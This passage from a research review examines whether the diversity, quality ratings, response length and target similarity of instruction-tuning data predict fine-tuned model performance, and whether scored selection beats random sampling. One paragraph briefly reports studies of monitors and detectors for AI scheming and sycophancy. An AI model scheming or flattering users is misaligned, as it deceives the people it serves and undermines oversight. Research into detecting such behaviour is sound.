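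They varied diversity at three levels. The coarsest was the number of topics, found by clustering embeddings of whole texts. The middle level was the number of tags, short labels that an LLM assigned to describe what a text is for. The finest was the number of distinct tokens, leaving out very common and very rare ones. For each level they built a series of datasets, typically seven, from the least to the most diverse they could make, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each. An LLM judge compared every model with one trained on 10,000 random examples, with 50 meaning a tie. Straight lines fitted to the results at 10,000 examples imply these changes in score from the least to the most diverse dataset:

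| Level | Diversity in instructions | Diversity in responses |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | +5.4 |

Models performed better when the responses contained more varied tokens, but worse when the instructions did. With 30,000 examples, the gain from token diversity in responses grew to about 10 points. Li and colleagues point out that the model trains directly on the response tokens. They suggest that recurring phrases in instructions may help the model learn what is being asked, but they did not test this.

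They also computed standard statistics for all the datasets of 10,000 examples. Mean response length had the highest correlation with the score, at 0.73. The entropy of the response tokens, which is high when many different tokens are about equally common, was second at 0.58. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text overlaps with the others, had the highest correlation among the instruction statistics, at 0.42. Its sign is apparently reversed, so that less overlap goes with better scores. If there were 42 datasets (six series of seven), the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.58 would be about 0.33 to 0.75.

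Li and colleagues held responses to about 500 tokens, because longer responses contain more distinct tokens and length could have explained the effect of token diversity. Performance still rose with diversity. The same trend appeared with Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B, and on two benchmarks that don't use an LLM judge. Those benchmarks matter because the main judge was the same model that had written the training responses.

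The clear positive relation between vocabulary diversity and performance disappeared when the unit of counting was words instead of the model's own tokens. This result is harder to explain, because if varied vocabulary were what helped, the unit should not matter so much.

### Worst cases and unfamiliar tasks

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* that diversity mainly improved a model's worst answers. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA-7B on data selected by a weighted sum of quality and facility location, a measure of diversity, and compared this with selecting for quality alone. Across five data collections, adding diversity raised the average score from a reward model by 1.5%, and the score on the lowest-scoring tenth of prompts by 5.2%.

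The other outcome, in which Claude 2 compared the models' answers with a reference model's, does not show the same pattern. Diversity improved this outcome by an average of 6.3% on the lowest-scoring tenth of prompts, but the published figures imply an average improvement of 8.0% on the highest-scoring tenth. The claim that diversity helps the worst cases most therefore depends on the reward model.

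Later work has tested the related idea that diversity helps most on tasks unlike the training data. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 300 models on subsets of synthetic data for mathematics and for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They measured diversity with G-Vendi, a Vendi score computed on gradients instead of embeddings. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change a model's weights, so two examples count as similar if they would push the weights in the same direction. They computed the gradients with a small model of half a billion parameters.

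G-Vendi had a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 with performance on unfamiliar benchmarks for both tasks. On tests from the same sources as the seed data, the correlation was weaker and dataset size mattered more. *SPARQ* (2025) similarly found that filtering synthetic problems for diversity helped on unfamiliar tests, while filtering for quality helped more on familiar ones. Neither study evaluated models' worst answers, so the original claim from 2023 remains largely untested.

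Jung and colleagues also tested what embeddings miss. They generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 seed problems but only 100 personas (invented characters that shape the wording and setting), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 examples each, training on the first set, which had more varied reasoning, gave a score of 54.8 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for the second. G-Vendi ranked the two sets correctly, but the Vendi score on embeddings ranked the second set higher because it covered more subjects and phrasings.

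### Similarity to the target task

Diversity may help partly because varied data are more likely to include examples similar to the test prompts. Bukharin and colleagues found that their diverse datasets contained the closest match to a test prompt more often than the datasets selected for quality alone. A developer who knows the target task can measure that similarity directly.

Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, did so with the Task2Vec alignment coefficient. Task2Vec represents a batch of data by how much each weight of a fixed model matters for predicting it. The coefficient is 1 minus the average distance between batches from the two datasets:

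$$\mathrm{alignment} = 1 - \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(u_i, v_j)$$

Here *u* stands for the representations of *m* batches from one dataset, *v* for those of *n* batches from the other, and *d* for the distance between two representations.

The target task was to translate mathematical statements from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Chawla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on several datasets of about 4,000 tokens each and measured its perplexity on the target text. Without fine-tuning, the perplexity was 78.7. Training data from the same source as the test data (alignment 0.95) reduced it to 41.8, while Wikipedia text (alignment 0.27) raised it to 94.9. Across six datasets, the published figures give an R-squared of 0.96. The paper also reports 0.987, which is roughly what the figures give when a dataset of Python code is excluded.

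The relation is strong, but it was easy to find because the datasets range from near-copies of the test format to encyclopedia articles. Also, 4,000 tokens is only a few pages of text. Lower perplexity doesn't mean that the model produced more correct translations, and nobody checked whether it did. In another comparison, 1,400 tokens from the benchmark gave a perplexity of 32.4, while about 4,100 less similar tokens gave 69.1. Chawla and colleagues conclude that alignment matters more than size, but the smaller dataset may have shared text with the test.

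Harada and colleagues compared ordinary instruction datasets by benchmark scores and found that similarity had almost no relation to the scores. The two results are compatible because similarity can separate relevant from irrelevant data and still be useless for choosing among ten plausible datasets. The two studies also measured similarity differently.

### Where the diversity results agree and disagree

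In all of these studies, models trained on narrow, repetitive data perform worse than models trained on the same amount of more varied data. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between diversity and accuracy on grade-school mathematics, but over only seven datasets. Most of this evidence comes from datasets that researchers drew from one pool or generated by one process, which keeps quality roughly constant. When developers compare datasets from different suppliers, quality may differ too, and the more diverse dataset could easily be the worse one.

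The findings on vocabulary conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers measured different kinds of variety. Yang and colleagues found lexical diversity useless, but they measured it with the type-token ratio, which described variety within each example. *From Macro to Micro* found the largest gains from token diversity in responses, using token counts that described variety across the whole dataset.

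The conflict between embedding-based and gradient-based measures of diversity is more serious, because it affects which data a developer would choose. The embedding-based measures worked fairly well for general chat, where covering more subjects is probably useful. In mathematics, they can give a high score to data that repeats the same few problems in new settings. The right measure seems to depend on the task, so a developer would have to validate one for each kind of task before relying on it.

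Diversity has predicted performance less well for models trained to detect unsafe behavior. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), scores that combined diversity with two quality measures had correlations of at most 0.49 with how well detectors caught problems such as sycophancy. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more diverse safety data helped monitors catch some unfamiliar failures, such as scheming, but made little difference to or hurt detection of others.

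## Do quality ratings and response length predict performance?

A dataset can cover many subjects in varied language and still be full of wrong or careless answers. Developers therefore rate the quality of individual examples and average the ratings over the dataset. This average often correlates with the fine-tuned model's performance, but so does response length, which takes almost no computation to measure. Longer responses also tend to get higher ratings, so it is hard to tell how much quality itself contributes.

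### How an example gets a quality score

An LLM judge can grade each example against written criteria. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison of more than 120 fine-tuning datasets, uses such judges to rate qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness. Some grades apply to the prompt alone and others to the prompt and response together.

A reward model gives a score without written criteria. Its developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, note which one people preferred, and train the model to give each response a number *r* that fits those choices:

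$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 50%. If the first scores 1 point higher, it is 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the predictions.

Three projects from 2023 popularized the idea that a small amount of good data is enough for fine-tuning. LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment", was a small, carefully chosen collection. AlpaGasus used an LLM's grades to pick the best examples from Alpaca. DEITA trained small models to score the complexity of prompts and the quality of responses.

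Later results support a weaker version of the idea. *OpenDataArena* divides each dataset's gain in performance by its number of examples. LIMA and the 817-example mathematics dataset LIMO did extremely well on this measure but often produced weaker models than large, well-made datasets. The measure favors small datasets by design, so 1,000 examples that add 1 point score higher than 100,000 that add 50. LIMO lowered the mathematics score of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three base models.

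### Ranking teachers by the quality of their answers

Quality scores have worked best for comparing different answers to the same prompts. In one such comparison in 2024, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on answers from 19 other models. The table shows how well several statistics reproduced the ranking of the resulting models.

| Predictor | Average Spearman correlation | Range over five base models |
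|---|---|---|
| Reward model ArmoRM 8B | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.66 |
| Reward model Skywork 8B | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Reward model Skywork 27B | 0.87 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| Response length | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Compatibility-adjusted reward | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.94 |

The choice of reward model made a large difference. With ArmoRM, the average reward predicted the ranking no better than response length did.

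Even good reward models made one kind of mistake. They usually gave higher scores to the larger models in a family, but these were not always better teachers. Answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, for instance, trained most of the base models better than answers from the 27-billion-parameter version. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model may be unable to learn from answers that are too far from what it already produces. Their compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) therefore lowers a dataset's average reward *r* according to its average loss *L* under the base model:

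$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

They set *β* to 3. A dataset with a reward of 12 and a loss of 1 scores 12/4, or 3.0, while one with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.6 scores 10/2.8, or about 3.6. The second dataset ranks higher because it fits the model better.

The evidence that this adjustment helps is weak. The adjustment raised the average correlation by only 0.02 over the Skywork 27B reward alone, and most of that gain came from one base model, Qwen2.5-3B. With 19 datasets, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues used the Skywork 8B model instead, the adjustment left the average correlation at 0.80.

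Another problem is that CAR depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary because the model learns only from differences between rewards. If every reward in the example were 10 points lower, the first dataset would score 0.5 and the second 0, which reverses their order.

Quality ratings did worse in a later study of mathematical reasoning. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write step-by-step solutions to 5,000 problems, fine-tuned five base models on each set, and measured accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Ignoring the sign, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.52 for LLM-rated quality and 0.53 for response length.

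These correlations were too weak to be useful for picking a good teacher. In a test with six candidates, choosing by either the LLM's ratings or response length would have selected Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, which was the fourth- or fifth-best teacher for every base model.

The best predictor in that study does not measure quality at all. The rank-surprisal ratio looks for solutions that the base model finds improbable but not strange:

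$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{rank}_k, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the base model gives to each token of the solution, and the rank is the token's place when all possible tokens are ordered by probability, with 1 the most likely. Lower ratios are better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, one with a probability of 0.01 and rank 20 has a ratio of 4.3, and one with a probability of 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of 0.9.

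The ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.86, but it fell to 0.70 when ranks were capped at 50 instead of 100. The ratio has not yet been tested outside mathematics and science questions. Such scores can also show higher correlations in the paper that introduces them than in other studies. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.78 for GRACE, its score for choosing teachers, but Yang, Lai and colleagues found an average of 0.59.

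### Length bias as a rival explanation

LLM judges also evaluated the fine-tuned models in Xu and colleagues' experiment. If those judges and the reward models both favor long answers, length could inflate the correlations.

Reward models tend to favor longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this to their training data, in which people more often chose the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward before any correction.

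The evidence on whether LLM judges prefer longer responses is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in pairwise comparisons, and *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.15 between length and a judge's score. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on medical questions, a response twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, even among answers to the same question rated by the same judge.

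People also prefer longer answers, so this preference is not necessarily a bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the preference for longer responses was 12.9% among people and 17.3% among LLM judges, so only the difference is clearly excess. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which methods for removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

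A regression fitted to the judge's verdicts can estimate the effect of length. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one with separate terms for the models' ability, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Removing the length term gives a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

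Xu and colleagues report win rates with and without this correction. They found that GPT-4 was a surprisingly poor teacher and suspected that the judges had penalized models trained on its answers for responding briefly. Without the correction, a model trained on GPT-4's answers won 5.7% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while one trained on answers from Qwen2.5-72B won 21.0%. With length controlled, the figures were 6.6% and 19.2%. The gap shrank from 15.3 to 12.6 points, so length explains less than a fifth of the gap, at least as this method measures length.

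### Scores across many datasets

Benchmarks with definite answers offer a stronger check because length alone cannot make a wrong answer count as correct. *OpenDataArena* covers more than 600 training runs and 22 benchmarks, most of which have definite answers. Response length was still the strongest positive predictor of performance, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 in mathematics and 0.40 overall, though the correlation in coding was −0.29. A judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the mathematics result.

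Length may still be a proxy for something else. The longest responses are step-by-step solutions, often written by recent reasoning models. Responses in OpenThoughts3, one of these datasets, average more than 14,000 tokens. Datasets also improved over time, possibly for reasons unrelated to length. Models fine-tuned on datasets from 2023 had average mathematics scores of around 35, compared with about 56 for datasets from the third quarter of 2025.

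*OpenDataArena* also trained Qwen2.5-7B differently on datasets with long reasoning, using a learning rate ten times higher than for the other datasets and cutting off examples at 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096. Some of the correlation between length and performance could therefore come from these settings. The effective sample is also smaller than 120, because many of the datasets reuse the same sources.

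Ratings of the response were more useful than ratings of the prompt. Judges' scores for the response's correctness and completeness correlated positively with performance in every setting that *OpenDataArena* describes. Prompt clarity had a correlation of −0.51 with performance in mathematics, and prompt complexity predicted little. The estimated probability that a prompt requires several steps of reasoning had a correlation of 0.54 in coding and −0.69 in mathematics.

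Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, found similar instability when they tested 18 scores in six fields. They fine-tuned three base models on 8 to 14 public datasets per field and correlated each score with benchmark results. The table shows the absolute value of the average Pearson correlation for three of the scores.

| Score | General | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
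|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| DEITA quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Similarity to a reference dataset | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

With only eight datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so many of these differences could be chance. But Liang and colleagues found that existing quality and diversity scores correlated positively with performance for some fields or base models and negatively for others. A developer who relied on such a score could choose the worse dataset.

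The most consistent score was the paper's own, which compares a dataset's embeddings with those of a trusted dataset from the target field. Its task was easier than the name "quality evaluation" suggests, because each group of datasets included many from other fields. A score that only distinguished mathematical text from other text could do well in mathematics. In finance and law, where only one dataset in eight was on the subject, the paper's score was weak too.

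### Response length relative to prompt length

Finished datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, instead sorted the examples within a dataset. They tested four measures:

- **Length** is the total number of tokens in the prompt and response.
- **Response ratio** is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
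- **Alignment** is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.
- **Semantic density** is higher when the response uses rarer tokens. A token that appears *f* times in the dataset's responses counts 1/(1 + ln(*f* + 1)), and the measure is the average over the response.

For each measure, they sorted the examples from low to high and divided them into three bins with about the same total number of tokens, which keeps training compute roughly equal. Bins with equal numbers of examples would give more text to the bin with longer examples. They fine-tuned a separate model on each bin, using LoRA for three passes over the data. Across two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), they did 48 runs.

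The two measures of performance were perplexity on held-out examples and Claude Sonnet 5's grades, from 1 to 10, for answers to 100 held-out prompts. Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its top bin gave clearly lower perplexity than its other bins, and the grades for that bin were toward the high end in all four combinations of model and dataset. However, the grades differed only slightly between bins, and their confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

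Alignment also seemed to work on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin did best. Necula and colleagues suspected that alignment owed part of its success to response ratio, so they checked where the examples with the highest ratios had ended up:

| Alignment bin | Share of high-ratio examples, Natural Instructions | Share of high-ratio examples, FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18.9% | 30.9% |
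| Middle | 32.4% | 49.2% |
| Highest | 48.7% | 20.0% |

In both datasets, the best alignment bin was the one with the most high-ratio examples. To test whether those examples were responsible, Necula and colleagues did a cross-ablation with 24 more training runs. They removed the top bin for response ratio, sorted the remaining examples by alignment and trained again. Then they did the reverse, removing the top bin for alignment and sorting by response ratio.

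Removing the high-ratio examples from FLAN before training Qwen eliminated the middle alignment bin's advantage, and the highest bin did best. The high-ratio examples had therefore caused that advantage, although alignment still had some predictive value of its own. Removing the high-alignment examples barely changed the results for response ratio.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the top alignment bin on FLAN held only a fifth of the high-ratio examples, so removing it left most of them in place. The overlap also doesn't explain the results for semantic density. Its top bin on FLAN contained 52.5% of the high-ratio examples but did not give the lowest perplexity.

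Necula and colleagues acknowledge that they used one random seed, 10% samples of the training data and models of only 8 and 9 billion parameters. They also note that they studied early training, so the results may not show which data would produce the best finished model.

Another problem is that response ratio may measure the amount of training signal more than its quality. The model learns mainly from response tokens, and bins with the same total number of tokens can contain very different numbers of response tokens. In FLAN's top bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median response 24.5. In the other two bins, the medians were 113.5 and 3. Judging roughly from these medians, responses made up over a third of the text in the top bin and less than 3% in the others.

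Many low-ratio examples ask for a single label, such as whether a long review is positive, while a high-ratio example might ask the model to write the review. When the total text is the same, a model unsurprisingly learns more from writing reviews than from labeling them. A model trained on high-ratio examples may also predict held-out text better simply because most of the response tokens in that text come from long answers. Comparing bins with equal numbers of response tokens would show whether the ratio predicts anything beyond the amount of text the model learns to write.

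## Does data chosen by these scores beat data chosen at random?

A score can correlate with performance across datasets because both depend on something else, such as response length. A more direct test is to use the score to choose training data. Researchers take a large pool of examples, fine-tune one model on the 10,000 that score highest and another on 10,000 drawn at random, and compare the two. If the score measures something that helps the model learn, the first model should do better. In most large tests since 2024, choosing examples by quality or difficulty scores has not consistently beaten random selection. Choosing examples that resemble a known target task has worked better.

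### What makes the comparison fair

A random sample is a strong baseline because it has roughly the same mix of subjects, lengths and difficulty as the pool it comes from. A random sample from a good pool will therefore also be good, and drawing it takes almost no compute.

Testing a selection method takes several random draws, because some draws produce better models than others. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from the same pool and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, and their scores on a coding benchmark ranged from 42.1 to 49.0. Using only one of these models as the baseline could make a method look better or worse than it is by a point or more. The selected data also needs several training runs, because chance affects their results too.

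The selected and random sets should be the same size, preferably in tokens. Otherwise, a score that favors long responses could produce better results just because the selected set contains more text. The main studies below all match the number of examples instead.

Scoring also takes compute that the developer could have used to train on more random data. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a model trained on the lowest-scoring examples as well as one trained on randomly chosen data. If the first does worse than the second, the score can at least identify data to avoid.

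### Changing the dataset, budget and benchmark

Two papers from October 2024 reported that popular selection methods often fail to beat random selection. In one of them, *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) asked whether a method that works in one setting also works in similar ones. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four datasets. They compared three random draws with four selection methods: AlpaGasus (which uses an LLM's grades), IFD, choosing the longest responses, and DEITA (which combines a quality score with a check for similarity to examples already chosen).

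On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares two models' answers to open-ended requests, only DEITA consistently beat randomly chosen data. The other methods' results depended on the dataset and the number of examples chosen. On the Dolly dataset, for instance, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000.

The choice of benchmark mattered as much. Random data did worst on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tasks. Results on AlpacaEval were almost unrelated to results on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, although both are supposed to measure instruction-following. In a more recent comparison, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, the ranking also depended on the benchmark. IFD beat DEITA on a newer version of AlpacaEval but lost to it on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems.

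Selecting data often cost more than it saved in training. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring Alpaca's 52,000 examples cost about $13 with AlpaGasus, $34 with DEITA and $111 with IFD, while training on the whole dataset cost about $16.

The scores did carry some information. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that none of the four methods had selected, and models trained on these samples usually did worst. However, one of the methods selects the longest responses, so the leftover responses were short, and their length alone might explain the result.

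Repeating the experiments with LoRA showed no visible correlation between a dataset's IFEval result under LoRA and its result under full fine-tuning. Either the two training methods work best with different data, or the differences between the selected datasets' results were mostly noise.

### Five random draws from a large pool

In the other paper from October 2024, Xia and colleagues used two much larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They selected 10,000 examples with each of six methods and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on them.

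There were five methods besides IFD. LESS compares gradients, SelectIT uses the model's own ratings, and total loss favors long responses to which the model assigns low probability. The other two select for diversity. DiverseEvol adds examples far from those already chosen, and ZIP selects text that compresses poorly. The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following.

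| Selection | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of five draws | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| Total loss | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |

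Of the 24 results for the six methods, 5 are above all five random draws and 10 are below all five. If the methods were equivalent to random selection, about 4 results would be above all five and about 4 below. The evidence in the table that some methods are worse than random selection is therefore stronger than the evidence that any are better.

Xia and colleagues also report a rank-based significance test, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92, and conclude that no method beats random selection. But the test had little chance of detecting an improvement, because each method had only one training run to compare with five random draws. If the test compared the runs' average scores, even a run that beat all five draws would have a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17, because it would rank first that often by chance.

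The published p-value of 0.77 for LESS, with Llama 3 on OpenHermes, matches a different calculation, which compares 7 numbers from the LESS run (six benchmark scores and their average) with the 35 such numbers from the random draws. These numbers are not independent, and pooling them mixes benchmarks whose typical scores differ by 20 points. A method that gained 3 points on every benchmark in that setting would still get a p-value of about 0.15.

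Xia and colleagues also didn't test some methods as their designers intended. LESS is meant to choose data for a specific task, but they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. DiverseEvol needed too much memory for a million examples, so they simplified it.

They had more success when they sorted the pool into clusters of similar examples and chose by token length within each cluster. With Llama 3, this scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, better than every random draw, but it gave no improvement with Qwen2. The Llama 3 model may have benefited simply from having more text to learn from. Its advantage on OpenHermes disappeared with 50,000 examples, where one random draw scored 55.6 and the length-based selection scored 55.4.

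### Why difficult examples can lose to random ones

Clustering also helped the method that selects by total loss. When Xia and colleagues applied this method within clusters of OpenHermes, Llama 3's score rose from 47.6 to 52.5, just below the average of 53.0 for random selection. This suggests the method had been choosing too narrow a range of examples.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested that explanation directly in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three datasets of multiple-choice questions, selecting between 1% and 75% of the data by five measures of difficulty, including perplexity. Random selection was consistently competitive and often best.

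To measure how well a selection covers the full dataset, they clustered the examples by the base model's activations. If *P* is the share of the full dataset in each cluster, *Q* is the share of the selected data and *M* is the average of the two, the mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

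If the full dataset is split equally between two clusters, a selection with the same split has a divergence of 0, and one taken entirely from a single cluster has a divergence of about 0.22 (with natural logarithms). Random selection had the lowest average divergence in every setting, and higher divergence went with lower accuracy (Spearman correlations from −0.71 to −0.90).

Those correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because they combine selections of different sizes. A sample of 75% of the data almost always resembles the full dataset more than a sample of 1% does, and also gives the model more to learn from. Comparing only selections of the same size would remove this confounder.

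Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage alone, taking one random example from each of many clusters. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection, which already covers a single task well. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of data, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in 1 and lost in 3. The margins were mostly between 1 and 4 points, so the advantage is plausible but not large.

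### Choosing data for a known task

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a method called RDS+ beat random selection by a wider margin. RDS+ selects training examples that resemble a small set of query examples from the target task. They used between 8 and 500 queries for each of seven benchmarks. Their main pool held 5.8 million examples from the sources of an earlier mixture called Tülu 2.

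RDS+ runs each text through a language model and takes the activations *h* of the last layer, one list of numbers per token. It averages them into a single embedding *e* for a text of *L* tokens:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\cdots+L}$$

In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens count more because the model has processed more of the text by then. RDS+ computes the cosine similarity between every query and every example in the pool. It then goes through the queries in turn, adding the most similar remaining example for each, until the training set is full. This prevents a few queries from determining the whole selection.

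The table shows Llama 2 7B's average score over the seven benchmarks. In the first two columns, the targeted methods select a separate set of 10,000 examples for each benchmark. In the last column, each method selects one set of 326,000 examples for all seven.

| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
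| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Each random score is an average of three runs, while the other scores come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 9 points. RDS+ improved when the pool grew, probably because a larger pool contains closer matches to the queries. Perplexity and IFD did worse with the larger pool.

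The results varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. With 326,000 examples, IFD had the best AlpacaEval score in the table's last column, 57.4 against 43.2 for balanced random selection. But on SQuAD, which asks for short answers taken from a passage, it scored 17.0 against 87.9. SQuAD penalizes wordy answers even when they are right, so the IFD model may have lost many of those points because its answers were too long.

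RDS+ had an easier problem than the other methods in the table because it only scores how well each example suits a particular task. A general quality score gives an example the same number whatever the purpose, but a worked mathematics problem may be excellent training for a mathematics test and useless for answering questions in Finnish. The RDS+ queries also show the format of the test. The gain was especially large on grade-school mathematics, where 10,000 examples chosen from the full pool gave a score of 33.9, about twice the score from random data.

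Ivison and colleagues tested how much this advantage depends on the queries by taking them from other sources. With queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, RDS+ averaged 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, almost as good as with queries from the benchmarks. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data selected from a second pool, 4.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 3. There, RDS+ averaged only 67.3 with Arena Hard queries, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with benchmark queries. The Arena Hard selection had the best AlpacaEval score but did very badly on SQuAD and on questions in many languages. Similarity therefore helps only when the queries represent what the model will be used for.

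Scoring a large pool also takes a lot of compute. A forward pass through the model takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so scoring 5.8 million examples takes nearly 100 times as much as training on 10,000 of them twice. RDS+ was worth the extra compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Scoring with a smaller model can reduce the compute needed. Data chosen with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average score of 61.9 across eight fine-tuned models, compared with 63.0 for data chosen with Llama 2 7B.

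### Later tests of targeted selection

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, retested RDS+ with three training runs per selection and three random draws. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000. Targeted methods often beat random selection when few examples were selected, but random selection caught up on several tasks as the number grew. With Llama 2 7B, RDS+ was the best method on grade-school mathematics at every selection size, but on coding it was about as good as random selection.

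They also checked whether similarity predicts performance across the whole pool. They ranked the pool by similarity to the queries, divided it into ten bands and trained a model on 500 examples from each. RDS+ similarity predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. LESS was a better predictor, particularly of loss on the queries, but lower loss did not always lead to higher benchmark scores.

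These results show that RDS+ similarity is a poor general predictor of performance. They don't contradict the large gains Ivison and colleagues reported, because Nayak and colleagues never selected from millions of examples. RDS+ selected longer examples than LESS did, so part of its success may again come from the amount of text.

Newer papers report further gains. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that targeted selection of 8,192 examples gave a lower test loss than random selection, with a slight improvement even when the pool and the target came from the same dataset. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) describes a method for choosing examples during training that adds only about 5% to the time per step. Over four runs, it beat the strongest competing method by more than the variation between runs in six of eight comparisons. Such a method may improve training, but a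 developer cannot use it to judge in advance how good a dataset is.

### What a tie with random selection means

When examples chosen by a score perform only as well as random examples from the same pool, they are no more useful as a set, but the score may still measure something that matters. For example, a selection of the best-written examples could tie with random data because the better writing adds 2 points to performance while the narrower range of subjects takes 2 points away.

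Selecting within clusters can separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of coverage. Pandia and colleagues took the hardest example from each cluster, measured by perplexity, instead of a random one, and found no improvement. In their setting, choosing harder examples did not help even when coverage was controlled for.

A tie is also weak evidence against a score when the pool leaves little room for improvement. Qwen2 scored 59.7 after training on all of OpenHermes, only 1.6 points above the average for 10,000 random examples. A quality score might be more useful in a pool with many wrong or garbled answers, because a random sample would include some of them. For the same reason, a score that cannot find the best examples in a good dataset may still distinguish that dataset from a bad one.

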